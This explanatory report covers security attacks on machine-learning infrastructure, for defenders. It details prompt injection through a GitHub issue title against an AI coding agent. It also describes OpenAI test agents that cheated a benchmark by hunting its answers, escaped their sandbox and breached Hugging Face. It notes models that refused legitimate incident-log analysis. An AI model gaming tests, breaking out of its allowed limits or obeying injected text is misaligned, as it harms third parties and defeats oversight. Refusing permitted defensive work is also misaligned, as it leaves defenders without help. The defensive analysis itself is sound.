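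An intruder with a good enough credential doesn't need to exploit a flaw. In *Abusing MLOps platforms to compromise ML models and enterprise data lakes*, Hawkins and Thompson of IBM's attack-simulation team, X-Force Red, assumed that an attacker already had one user's credential and examined what it would give access to. They demonstrated three scenarios on commercial platforms.

| Platform | How the attacker gets a credential | What it opens |
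|---|---|---|
| Azure Machine Learning (Microsoft) | Tricks a data scientist into approving the attacker's login | Any models available to the data scientist |
| BigML | Finds a key in public code | The organisation's private datasets |
| Vertex AI (Google) | Takes over an office computer, then moves to an engineer's workstation and copies the access tokens there | Every model the engineer can access |

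In all three, the attacker then used the programming interface that customers use for their own scripts, and the platform responded as it would have to the real user. Hawkins and Thompson also showed how an attacker with this kind of access could poison training data, and they released a tool, MLOKit, that lets defenders rehearse the attacks. Hawkins later extended the approach to other training platforms, including Amazon SageMaker and MLflow.

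These were demonstrations, and a well-run platform could restrict a data scientist to one project. But the two researchers found few public rules for detecting this sort of misuse. It is hard to detect because each request looks legitimate on its own. A defender has to notice a change in behaviour, such as an engineer who normally exports one model a month suddenly exporting all of them.

### Faulty sign-in between connected services

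Many services use single sign-on, which lets people sign in with an account they already have elsewhere. The service sends the user to an identity provider, which checks the password and sends back a confirmation of who the user is. People need fewer passwords this way, and it is safe as long as a confirmation meant for one service can't be used to sign in to another. If it can, an intruder who breaks into the least protected service can get into all the others.

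OpenAI had this problem in July 2026. Its public help forum offered "Sign in with OpenAI", and staff used the forum too. Three researchers at the security start-up Hacktron suspected that whoever controlled the forum could gain further access. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) describes how they tested this.

The researchers began on 23 July with the forum's image uploads. The forum passed images in one format, common on iPhones, to open-source software called libheif. Its developers had fixed a memory error about a year earlier without marking it as a security fix, and the fix never reached the version the forum used. The researchers could use a specially made image to run their own code on the forum's server. They had control of the server by the early morning of 25 July.

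The second flaw, which was OpenAI's own, let the researchers use the forum to take over the ChatGPT accounts of people who had signed in there, along with their accounts for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Some belonged to OpenAI employees, one of whom had connected Codex to GitHub, where OpenAI keeps its internal code. Trent (2026), in *Claude Didn't Hack OpenAI. OpenAI's OpSec Did*, stresses that an attacker could have done the same from any other compromised service that used the same sign-in.

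Hacktron reached the code repository in less than 72 hours, with AI doing some of the difficult work. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 had struggled over several sessions to write a reliable attack on the image software. Opus 5, released on the evening of 24 July, produced a working version in about three hours. Hacktron's wider search for the same weakness at other companies cost less than $3,000 in model use. Trent argues that people made the important decisions, since they chose the target and found the sign-in flaw. That seems right, but the model's work used to require a rare specialist.

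This test was only partly authorised, though some descriptions call it an authorised test. Hacktron reported its findings through OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding flaws, and received $6,500. But OpenAI says the programme explicitly excluded testing on the forum and that the payment was only for the sign-in flaw. OpenAI confirmed a fix about 14 hours after the first report.

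The researchers stopped at the repository. To prove they had access, they used the employee's Codex account to propose a harmless change to a documentation file. Another person would normally review such a change before it was accepted. The researchers say they avoided reading anything sensitive. They also say they could in theory have reached Slack messages and email through other connected accounts, but they didn't try. They don't claim to have reached model weights, training data or the machines that train OpenAI's models.

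In *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI's GitHub repository using Claude*, Deutscher (2026) relays a Wall Street Journal report that the repository contained OpenAI's "algorithmic secrets". Brass-Gershovich and colleagues want companies to protect this kind of knowledge separately from weights. A thief who read the code could have taken those secrets without access to a GPU.

### One identity, too many doors

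All four routes led to serious access because one identity gave access to too much. A login for a help forum led to OpenAI's internal code. A job from a stranger ran with all the credentials of a Ray cluster. One data scientist's token could export any model they could see, and Fireworks' internal credentials gave access to the secrets of several customers.

A list of permissions, like the one for the pump project, shows only what an identity can reach directly. To find everything it can reach, a team has to list what the identity can read, look for credentials there, add whatever those credentials open, and repeat until nothing new turns up. Cursor's key gave Fireworks access to a store of agent traces, and a permissions list would have recorded only that. Searching the traces would have turned up credentials that could be used to tamper with software that Cursor's users install.

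The pump company could start by checking for storage keys in the job logs that its coding agent can read. Narrow permissions and short-lived credentials shorten these chains of access, but the company first has to know the chains exist.

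## How can a shared file attack whoever opens it?

An attacker without a credential can get someone who has one to run the attacker's code. In the pump project, the training engineer downloads a public model and loads it in a job that runs as the service account. If loading the file also runs code, that code can read the training data, the checkpoints and any storage keys the job can access. The logs would show no unusual login.

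These attacks all work because a program runs commands from a file that its user thinks of as data. Most people would hesitate to run a stranger's program, but a model looks like a large table of numbers and a dataset looks like a spreadsheet.

### Pickle files

Pickle is Python's built-in format for saving objects, and PyTorch, a widely used library for training models, relies on it. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object. When a program loads the file, a small interpreter inside Python carries out the instructions one by one. Some supply a number or a piece of text, while others import functions from any Python library on the machine or call them.

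A harmless model file might import a PyTorch function that builds tables of numbers, then call it to recreate the weights. A malicious file can instead import and call a function that runs operating-system commands. These commands run during loading, with all the permissions of the program that opened the file, and the model may still work perfectly afterwards.

Python's documentation warns people never to load pickle files from untrusted sources, but people kept using the format because it is convenient. *PickleBall* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) found pickle files in 44.9% of the Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked only at popular repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 and found pickle files in 9.3%. The second figure leaves out older models, so the two aren't directly comparable,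 but pickle does seem to be less common among new models. Even so, OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM published some of the pickle files in the newer group.

PyTorch now loads files by default with a restricted reader, which lets a file call only functions on a short approved list. In tests by Kellas and colleagues, the reader blocked all 84 malicious models but also refused 95 of 252 harmless ones. People tend to turn off a protection that breaks more than a third of their models. The maintainers of flair, a language-processing library, turned it off in the library's own code, so flair users may never learn that it existed. Kellas and colleagues built a tool called PickleBall, which works out which functions each library's models need. It also blocked every malicious model, but refused only 51 of the harmless ones.

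The approved list may not block every attack either. In *ShadowPickle*, Pradhan, Nambiar and Soremekun (2026) report an attack that gets past PyTorch's restricted reader. Three months later, however, Qin and colleagues wrote that nobody had found a way to combine the approved functions into an attack.

### What safetensors prevents

Files in the Safetensors format contain no instructions to carry out. Each file starts with a header, a short structured text that lists the name, size and position of each table of weights. The rest is raw numbers, which the loader puts in place using the header. Hugging Face created the format to replace pickle, and it is now the default on the company's site, according to Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026). The header can't exceed 100 megabytes, which stops a malformed file from filling the computer's memory.

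EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* reports that the security company Trail of Bits audited safetensors in 2023 and found no critical flaw that would let a file run code. The developers did have to fix a flaw that allowed a single file to be valid in two formats at once. Trail of Bits' *EleutherAI Security Assessment* (2023) also lists a serious problem outside the format itself, in the tool that converted PyTorch files to safetensors. That tool could run malicious code. A team that converts a stranger's pickle file still has to open it once, and should do so on an isolated machine without credentials.

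Publishers often keep the old pickle copy of a model beside the safetensors version. Kellas and colleagues found that repositories with both formats received 1.7 billion downloads a month. People who fine-tune a model may also add a pickle file of their training settings, even when the original release had none.

The format also doesn't check whether the numbers are good. A poisoned model keeps its backdoor when someone saves it as safetensors. If the pump company downloads such a file, the file can't steal its storage key, but the model can still give mechanics bad advice. The file also doesn't include the code that arranges the numbers into a working model, so the company has to get that code separately.

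### Code that comes with the model

The code needed to run common model designs is already in a standard library. When researchers invent a new design, they usually publish Python code along with the weights. Hugging Face's Transformers library downloads and runs this code if the user turns on a setting called *trust_remote_code*. The code then has the same access to the machine as anything else the user runs.

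In *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting*, Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) measured how common such code is on five platforms. They searched for repositories with a "custom code" tag or file names that loading software looks for, and included everything on OpenMMLab, which has its own loading library.

| Platform | Repositories | With custom loading code | Share |
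|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 2,107,935 | 36,697 | 1.7% |
| OpenCSG | 192,556 | 6,165 | 3.2% |
| ModelScope | 68,736 | 3,193 | 4.6% |
| PyTorch Hub | 26 | 26 | 100% |
| OpenMMLab | 16 | 16 | 100% |

That makes about 46,000 repositories, though some are probably copies, since OpenCSG mirrors other sites. Siddiq and colleagues then traced which of the 128,487 Python files in them could run during loading. They kept 67,009 and checked them with three programs that look for insecure code and one that looks for known malware.

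The results are weak evidence of malice. The most common warning from one checker was about "assert" statements, which are an ordinary programming habit. On Hugging Face, more than 80% of the malware program's matches were for a 3D-graphics file format. The number of repositories is more worrying, because in each one a publisher, or someone who has stolen the publisher's password, can change code that other people's machines will run. None of the five platforms isolates that code while a model loads. Only OpenMMLab has its maintainers review every contribution, which is practical for its 16 repositories but would not be for a platform with two million.

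Siddiq and colleagues also read 612 developer discussions of these trust settings. Some developers believed that turning the setting on let the library read only descriptive information about a model. Others confused it with choosing a fixed version of the model, which is a separate setting. Many just reported that a model wouldn't load, and a developer in that position will probably paste in whatever line makes the error disappear. The researchers found the discussions by searching for the settings' names, so the sample can't show how common each mistake is among developers generally.

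### Configuration files, datasets and notebooks

A configuration file can be unsafe even though it is usually a page of readable text and looks even more harmless than a model. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) show why in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models*. They compared how five machine-learning libraries and five model-sharing sites handle security. They then examined the code of Keras and Skops, two tools advertised as loading complete models more safely by describing them in structured text instead of pickle.

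Digregorio and colleagues found six previously unknown flaws, three in each tool, all of which let a model file run an attacker's code. The text in a Keras model file could name an ordinary Python function as though it were a layer of the model, and Keras would call it. The developers responded by restricting Keras to trusted code, mostly its own. The researchers then found that a file could use one of Keras's own functions to turn off "safe mode", the setting meant to block dangerous files. With files in an older format, Keras accepted the safe-mode setting but ignored it without warning.

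The developers have fixed all six flaws. But Google's security team, which handled the Keras reports, told the researchers it would no longer treat safe mode as a security boundary, because "models are code". Safetensors has a header in the same kind of text but is safer because its loader uses the text only to find numbers.

Digregorio and colleagues also surveyed 53 people who had loaded or shared models, without telling them that the study was about security. Participants rated from 1 to 10 how comfortable they were running short programs that loaded a shared model. With Keras's safe mode off, the average was 4.5, and 44 people worried that the model might run code. With safe mode on, the average was 7.8, and eight people worried. PyTorch's unrestricted pickle setting averaged 5.9, although it is just as dangerous as Keras with safe mode off. The setting names may explain part of the gap,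 since "safe_mode=False" sounds like a warning and "weights_only=False" doesn't. The sample was small and recruited partly through social media, but the effect of the safe-mode label was large.

Datasets can carry code too. Some come with a loader, a script that downloads and arranges the files, and running it means running the publisher's code. Digregorio and colleagues cite earlier monitoring of Hugging Face that found 91 malicious models and several poisoned dataset scripts in three months. A malicious dataset also played a part in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. A team can avoid most of this risk by choosing datasets that are plain tables or text. If the team needs a loader, it can run the script once in an isolated job with no credentials and keep only the output.

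Notebooks are more obviously code, but people share them like documents. Opening one in Jupyter, the most common notebook software, normally just displays the text and saved results. Harmful code in a notebook can act once the user runs it. Users often run the whole notebook with a single click, and one bad line among two hundred lines of charting code is easy to miss. If an intruder used the doctoral student's account to send a notebook to the pump company's data engineer, and the engineer ran it, the intruder's code could change the training data because it would run with the engineer's permissions.

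### How well do malware scanners work?

Model-sharing sites could in principle catch malicious files before anyone downloads them. Hugging Face scans and labels uploads. Of the 53 people surveyed, 39 said such sites made them more comfortable.

Qin and colleagues compared their scanner, DITTO, with three others on 1,051 pickle models, 92 of which were malicious.

| Scanner | Files it could read | Malicious files missed | Harmless files flagged |
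|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 8.4% | 4.9% |
| PickleScan (used by Hugging Face) | 98.3% | 0% | 28.7% |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 1.2% | 99.5% |
| DITTO | 100% | 0% | 0.7% |

The last two columns count only files that the scanner managed to read, so ModelScan's result is worse than it looks. The three older scanners mainly check which functions a file imports, which isn't enough because harmless and malicious files can use the same function. Qin and colleagues inspected by hand all 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled "unsafe" in their sample of popular repositories, and found nothing malicious. Most were image-recognition models that used a common Python function to look up one of their own parts.

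The scanner DITTO follows a file's instructions without carrying out the risky ones, then uses a language model to judge whether the instructions look like the normal steps for rebuilding a model. Its accuracy depends heavily on which language model it uses. With one small OpenAI model, it missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. Qin and colleagues built both the scanner and the test, so DITTO could do worse against attackers who have studied it.

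False alarms matter a great deal when malicious files are rare. If 10 of every 10,000 uploads are malicious, then at the rates in the table PickleScan would catch all ten but also flag about 2,870 harmless files, or 287 for every malicious one. Hardly anyone would keep investigating that many false alarms, whereas a small team could check the 70 or so that DITTO would raise.

A clean scan result can also mean that no scanner checked the file. With Hugging Face's permission, Digregorio and colleagues uploaded their attacks on Keras and Skops to the site several weeks after the flaws became public. The site labelled two of the Skops attacks "Safe" because none of its scanners supported the format. It also labelled two harmless Keras models "Unsafe".

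Pickle has no official specification, which makes scanning even harder. Python includes three separate programs for reading it, and scanners often use a different one from the one that loads the model. *PickleFuzzer* (Applegate and Kellas, 2026) generated test files automatically and found 14 ways the three programs disagree, four of which could let a malicious file past a scanner. Scanning is still worth doing because it catches known attacks with little effort, but a "safe" label is a poor reason to open a file on a machine that holds valuable credentials.

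### Is it enough to trust known publishers?

A simpler rule is to download only from publishers you know. It would have protected people from a fake that the security company HiddenLayer found on 7 May 2026. In April, OpenAI had released Privacy Filter, a model that finds and removes personal information in text (The Hacker News, 2026). HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes the fake copy, which came from an unrelated account and reproduced OpenAI's description almost word for word.

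The fake's instructions differed only in telling users to download the repository and run a script. The script appeared to load and train a model while it fetched a program that stole passwords, login sessions and cryptocurrency wallets from Windows computers. HiddenLayer advised anyone who had run the script on Windows to wipe the machine and replace every credential stored there.

The repository reached first place on Hugging Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads and 667 likes in under 18 hours. HiddenLayer thinks someone almost certainly inflated these numbers, since 657 of the accounts that liked it had names in one of two machine-generated patterns. The repository's popularity made it look trustworthy until Hugging Face removed it. The number of real victims is unknown.

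Checking the publisher's name would have exposed this fake. But that check works only if nobody else can upload under the publisher's name, and the leaked Hugging Face tokens that Lasso found in 2023 would have let a stranger change Meta's own models. Hugging Face's "verified" badge doesn't help here, because it shows which organisation an account belongs to, not whether its files are safe.

A stranger can also take over an old account name. *Model Namespace Reuse*, by Palo Alto Networks' research team Unit 42, explains that when an organisation deleted its Hugging Face account, anyone could register the old name. If the organisation had first moved its models to a new account, Hugging Face redirected requests for the old address. According to SC Media, the redirect stopped working once someone else registered the old name and uploaded a model with the same title. A program written years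 earlier to fetch the original model would then download the stranger's version without any error.

Unit 42 found abandoned names like this in Google's and Microsoft's model catalogues. It registered some of them and showed that it could run code on the cloud systems behind the catalogues. This was a research demonstration, but OODA Loop's *AI Supply Chain Attack Method Demonstrated Against Google, Microsoft Products* reports that thousands of open-source projects were vulnerable to the same attack.

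So a good reputation is a sensible reason to choose a model, but it doesn't justify downloading the model again every time a job starts. The pump company should record the exact version it has checked, keep its own copy and load only that copy. A later account takeover then can't change what its jobs run. This doesn't help if the first copy was already malicious. Model signing ties a file to a publisher's key, but it can't show that the publisher's code is harmless.

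### Text that a coding agent obeys

AI agents can turn plain text into commands. A language model receives its developer's instructions, its user's request and the contents of any files it reads as one stream of text, and it can't reliably separate instructions from other text. Prompt injection means putting text where a model will read it, so that the model follows it as an instruction. The text could be in a comment, an error message or a fault report. Switching to a safer file format can't fix this, because an agent has to read ordinary language to be useful.

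A malicious file can also target the scanner that checks it. Qin and colleagues hid an instruction to ignore warnings in a malicious file, but the language model in the scanner DITTO still recognised the attack. They concede that a more sophisticated attempt might succeed.

The harm an injection can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do. If an agent can only read bug reports and label them, an attacker can get it to attach the wrong label. If it can run commands with its user's permissions, the attacker can in effect run commands as that user.

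Cline, a popular AI coding tool, had this problem in February 2026. Its developers used Anthropic's Claude Code to sort bug reports submitted on GitHub. The software developer Simon Willison (2026), summarising research by Adnan Khan, explains that anyone could start Claude Code by submitting a report, and that the report's title became part of the agent's instructions. The agent could run commands and read and write files, so a title worded like an error message could lead it to run a stranger's code.

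The sorting job had no permission to publish new versions of Cline, but it shared a cache, a store of files that speeds up later jobs, with the job that built Cline's nightly releases. An attacker could use the agent to plant altered files in the cache. When the release job loaded them, the attacker could steal that job's credential for npm, a public collection of software packages. Khan had reported the flaw, but Willison says Cline was slow to deal with it.

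On 17 February an unknown person used a stolen npm credential to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. It installed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on users' machines without asking, but the intruder could have included something much worse. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* reports that the version stayed available for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) reports about 4,000 downloads, although some machines may have downloaded it more than once. According to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680*, Cline withdrew the version and cancelled the credential that day, and found no evidence that anyone had obtained user data.

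The injection was serious because the agent had abilities it didn't need and because two jobs shared files even though strangers could start one of them and the other held a valuable key.

The pump project has a similar weakness. Its coding agent reads job logs, and a log may quote a fault report that the training code failed to process. Anyone who can submit a fault report can put text in front of the agent. If the agent followed an instruction hidden in that text, it could access the training data and checkpoints through its test jobs, which run without approval. The company could run those jobs under a separate account that can access only made-up fault reports and an empty folder for results.

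## What happened in the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face?

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face announced that an intruder had spent a weekend inside the systems behind its public site. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the intruder was an autonomous AI agent that got in by uploading a malicious dataset. The company didn't know whose agent it was.

Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. It had been measuring how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research prototype could exploit software flaws, and had made them less likely to refuse so that it could measure their full ability (OpenAI, 2026). The test was based on ExploitGym, a set of 898 real flaws for which a model has to write working attacks. The models guessed that Hugging Face might store the solutions and searched for them. They got out of the test environment through a previously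 unknown flaw in one of the few services they were allowed to use. The security professor Alan Woodward told Scientific American that the agent, which headlines described as "rogue", had done what it was asked to do, by cheating.

On 27 July Hugging Face published a timeline of the attack. According to its summary, quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026), the agents attacked Hugging Face from a machine that a customer of another company had left open to the internet.

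### From a dataset to the internal clusters

Hugging Face automatically processes uploaded datasets so that visitors can preview and search them. Programs called workers do this on the company's own machines, and in July they held production credentials while they read strangers' files. The agents uploaded a dataset whose settings told a worker to load data from the worker's own disk. The worker returned the contents, including its environment variables, as if they were rows of the dataset. Hugging Face had stored passwords and tokens in those variables. The intruder at Fireworks AI later found customers' keys in environment variables too.

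No code had run at this point. Hatagale's *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* explains that Hugging Face restricted where datasets could load from, but only for web addresses. This restriction had blocked an earlier attempt to make a worker fetch credentials over the network. Refusing references to local files would have stopped this attempt too, and keeping long-lived secrets out of environment variables would have left much less to read.

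The agents then got a worker to run their code. A dataset's settings could contain a template, which is text with expressions that software replaces with their results. The worker evaluated these expressions without limiting what they could do, so an expression could start a program. By OpenAI's count, the agents ran code on 41 workers. Treating the settings as plain text would have prevented this, and running workers without credentials or a route to the rest of the network would have contained the attack.

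Each worker ran in a container, which separates a program from the rest of its machine. Two permissions helped the agents get out. First, the workers could reach the cloud provider's metadata service, an internal address where a machine can fetch its own temporary credentials. The agents used those credentials to pose as the machine and request tokens for other service accounts. Second, one of these accounts, which was meant for attaching storage, could also start containers anywhere in the cluster. No admission policy, meaning a rule about which containers a cluster accepts, rejected containers with full access to the host's files.

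So the agents started such a container. Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026) puts their takeover of the host at 19:53 UTC on Saturday 11 July. They spread to eleven machines and set up their containers to come back if deleted. Blocking the metadata service would have stopped them from posing as the machine. An admission policy against such containers would have kept them off the host, even with the storage account's overly broad permissions.

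Half an hour later, the agents read a single stored secret that contained 136 production keys. They also found a signing key, which Hugging Face used to mark identity tokens as genuine. A stolen token eventually expires, but someone with the signing key can keep making new ones. Companies can keep such a key in a hardware device that signs tokens without releasing the key. An intruder might still get the device to sign something, but only until the company shut off access. Storing the 136 keys separately, each readable only by the service that needed it, would also have slowed the agents.

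One of the stolen credentials gave the agents unlimited administrator rights on several internal clusters. Hugging Face had used the same credential on all of them for its broker, a program that gives other systems access to the clusters. In its timeline, quoted in Delinea's *Every credential was a read*, the company admitted that "we had wrongly provisioned that broker". The agents had the credential by 22:43, less than three hours after taking over the first machine. With a separate credential for each cluster, limited to the rights the broker needed there, one stolen credential would not have given access to them all.

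OpenAI reports administrator-level access to one connected cluster and, in another, a container with access to its host's files. But according to Hatagale's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, the agents gained full administrator rights on two clusters within a second. The accounts may differ because one describes what the credential allowed and the other describes what the agents' own records show they did with it.

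Another stolen key let the agents join the company's private network, where they downloaded four private code repositories. They could also write to the company's code, and they proposed a change to one repository. The proposal started an automated build, but nobody accepted the change and it never reached users. Requiring a person's approval before such builds run would have prevented the build.

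Some of the defences worked. Hatagale notes that the cloud account's permissions blocked every real change the agents tried to make to it. The agents were also fairly careful. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) cites an engineer at Hugging Face as saying that the agents issued every destructive cloud command with a setting that only simulates the result.

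### What they took, and what they may have changed

Investigators recovered about 17,600 actions from a period of four and a half days. The agents spent about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face. *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, by noze, breaks the actions down by day.

| Date in July | Recovered actions | Main activity |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 3,779 | Leaving the test environment, setting up communications |
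| 10 | 1,135 | Looking for ways in |
| 11 | 7,677 | Taking over machines and clusters |
| 12 | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network and code |
| 13 | 1,130 | Copying data out, keeping access, cleaning up |

Most of these actions failed or produced nothing useful, and only 56 moved data out. The investigators got the list largely from logs the agents left on the outside machine, so it may be missing some actions.

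The agents accessed the contents of five customer datasets. The datasets' names and files suggest that all five held challenges or solutions from ExploitGym or CyberGym, a related benchmark. Hugging Face found that the only customer records the agents read were technical data about searches on its dataset service. The agents also read an internal database but didn't change it, and network records showed no bulk copying from it.

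Hugging Face found no evidence that anyone had tampered with public models, datasets or hosted applications. It could check its published software packages and container images for tampering directly, by comparing their digests with the expected ones. A digest is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents that in practice changes whenever the file does. Matching digests are strong evidence that a file is unaltered, provided the intruder couldn't also change the expected digests.

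"No evidence" is a weaker finding for the models on the site, because it depends on what the logs recorded and how well investigators could read them. An intruder with a valid write token or the signing key could have made a change that looked like an ordinary update by the model's owner. The agents had also disguised much of their data, and a plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that investigators eventually recovered after working out the encoding. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* similarly points out that finding no unauthorised package releases doesn't show that nobody had the access to make one.

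Still, tampering seems unlikely. The agents were looking for answers to a test, and altering someone's language model wouldn't have helped them find any. The records from both companies fit that aim, and OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to help check its account. But an intruder could have used the same access to plant a backdoor. If the pump company had saved a copy of its public model before 9 July, it could compare that copy with the current one to find out whether its model was altered.

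### Who noticed, and when

Hugging Face's monitoring system, which uses a language model to sort security warnings, detected the attack but didn't rate the alert as serious enough to page the staff on call. As a result, the company lost time over a weekend. Rob T. Lee, who co-wrote a study of the incident, explains on the website of the training organisation SANS that each of the agents' first probes was too weak a signal to trigger an escalation by itself.

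MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that the agents were hard to remove because they found new ways in as defenders closed old ones. Their last recovered action was at 14:14 UTC on Monday 13 July, after the security team had cut their network access. According to Lee, Hugging Face then rebuilt about a third of its infrastructure from clean copies. The agents had left pieces of benchmark code everywhere, and responders couldn't tell these from real rootkits, which are programs that hide an intruder's presence.

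To reconstruct the attack, Hugging Face used language models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. It first tried Anthropic's Opus and Fable models, but they refused much of the work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the models' safeguards couldn't distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone carrying one out. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines, so the stolen credentials in the logs never went to another company. The analysis took hours instead of the days it would normally take.

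Hugging Face now advises other defenders to choose and test such a model before they need it. That seems sensible even for a company whose usual AI provider is more accommodating, because it should be especially wary of sending incident logs elsewhere in a hurry.

OpenAI took longer to understand what had happened. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether its own data was affected. Two days later, an alert about unusual activity in its research systems led it to the ExploitGym test. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after the breach (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). This made OpenAI realise, a week after the agents' last action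 at Hugging Face, that the two companies were investigating the same attack.

Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its chief executive, Clément Delangue, later said he strongly believed OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

### What both companies changed

Hugging Face closed both attack routes that used its dataset settings, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the stolen credentials. It also tightened the rules on which containers its clusters accept. Containers can no longer reach the metadata service, so an attacker who compromises one worker can collect fewer credentials. A serious alert now pages someone within minutes, any day of the week.

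OpenAI now requires high-risk or untrusted code written by models under test to run in a virtual machine, which has its own operating system and is harder to escape than a container. Two network barriers restrict what that code can reach, one around the virtual machine and one around the whole cluster. If each barrier had a 5% chance of failing against some attack, and the failures were independent, both would fail 0.25% of the time. A shared service that both barriers allow traffic to would undo much of that benefit, so OpenAI is also isolating, restricting or replacing such services.

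OpenAI has also added monitors. When one raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the models broke into Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for. In June, its staff had already traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym test and decided not to stop it.

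Lee also recommends planting fake credentials and systems, because agents have trouble telling them from real ones. If one of the 136 keys had been a decoy, any attempt to use it would have been a clear sign of an intruder, since no employee would have had a reason to use it. OpenAI is adding such tripwires.

### Ordinary weaknesses or a new kind of attack?

Many security specialists see a familiar kind of breach with an unusual attacker. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* recommends the usual remedies of narrow permissions, short-lived credentials and monitoring of the accounts that programs use. noze traces the most serious damage to mistakes that a person could have found and corrected at any time, such as the overpowered connector. Experiments have also escaped by accident before. Schneier compares the incident to the Morris worm, a program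 that got out of control on the early internet in 1988.

Others think the breach was a new kind of event because it had no human operator. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Hugging Face Incident Initial Post-Mortem* (2026), which Lee co-wrote, calls it the first publicly documented fully autonomous attack. That is debatable, because Sysdig had reported an autonomous ransomware attack earlier in July, according to Fortune (2026). Sysdig soon found a new version that targeted trained AI models, which are expensive to replace and may have no backup.

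The pace of the attack was unusual. On 11 July, the agents averaged one recorded action every 11 seconds over the whole day. Automated scanners have long been faster, but they mostly repeat a fixed list of tests, whereas these agents read each result, chose what to try next and shared what they learned. Willison quotes Hugging Face's conclusion that "machine-speed offense makes ordinary weaknesses more expensive for defenders."

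The ordinary weaknesses explain most of the breach. If the connector credential had not been shared, or if the missing admission policy had been in place, even a very fast attacker would have had to find another way. The same fixes work against human attackers. Speed matters more for detection. If a human intruder had taken two weeks over these steps, an alert that nobody read until Monday might still have been early enough. The agents got from one machine to an administrator's credential for several clusters in one Saturday evening.

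Hatagale suggests that other companies replay the recorded attack against copies of their own systems and note which action first triggers an alert. They should also check whether normal work triggers the same alert, because staff will soon ignore one that often goes off during routine work.

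## How well does isolation keep users of one platform apart?

Operators can separate tenants with accounts and folders, containers, virtual machines or separate hardware, listed from weakest to strongest. Tenants share some part of the platform under all of these options, and a flaw in any shared part can let an attacker in one tenant reach another.

| Separation | What tenants still share | What one serious flaw can expose |
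|---|---|---|
| Accounts and folders | The operating system, storage and usually the GPUs | Everything on the machine |
| Containers | The core of the operating system and the GPU support software | Every container on the machine |
| Virtual machines | The hypervisor (the program that runs them), processor, memory and sometimes the GPU | Every virtual machine on the host |
| Separate hardware | The network, storage and administrators' accounts | Whatever those accounts can reach |

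Even separate hardware depends on how people manage it, as Hugging Face found after using one administrator credential on several clusters.

### Accounts, folders and the kernel

On a traditional research cluster, each user has an account and a folder, and the kernel, the core of the operating system, checks which files each user may open. A user who exploits a flaw in the kernel may get root access (full administrator rights on the machine), and file permissions then no longer protect anyone.

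Pennsylvania State University dealt with such a flaw, Dirty Frag, on 7 May 2026. Exploiting it required certain kernel modules, which are optional parts of the kernel that a machine loads when needed. The university's cluster didn't normally load these modules. According to Penn State ICDS's *Security Advisory 2026-05-07* (2026), staff quickly disabled them without restarting machines or interrupting jobs.

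The operators were lucky that the flaw was in a part of the kernel that not every job uses. Otherwise, they would probably have had to install a new kernel and restart the machines, and each training job would have lost its work since the last checkpoint. Operators can disable unused kernel modules before anyone finds a flaw in them.

### Containers and the software that connects them to GPUs

Containers are popular for training jobs because they start quickly and let each team use its own files and library versions. But all the containers on a machine share the same kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container.

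GPUs add another shared component. A container needs software on the host machine to use a GPU, and for NVIDIA GPUs this software is the NVIDIA Container Toolkit. As a container starts, the toolkit runs small programs called hooks, which connect the container to the host's GPU drivers. The hooks run on the host with high privileges.

In May 2025 the security company Wiz reported a flaw in one of these hooks. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook took some of its settings from the container's image, the package of files from which the container starts. With three lines of build instructions, an attacker could create an image whose settings made the hook load a file from that same image. The attacker's code then ran as root on the host, where it could reach every other customer's data and models.

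NVIDIA published a fix on 15 July 2025. Its advisory, as quoted by The Hacker News (2025), lists "data tampering" among the possible results, so an attacker could have altered someone's training run as well as copied their weights. Operators who couldn't update immediately could turn off the faulty hook.

According to Wiz, the vulnerable machine can be attacked even if it isn't reachable from the internet, because the attack arrives inside the image. On a platform where customers bring their own images, any customer can deliver it. Wiz demonstrated the escape but didn't report that criminals had used it.

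Wiz had found a similar flaw in the same toolkit a year earlier, and operators should probably expect a third such flaw. Wiz concludes that containers "are not a strong security barrier" and that platforms with many customers need at least one stronger barrier, such as virtual machines.

### Findings at cloud services

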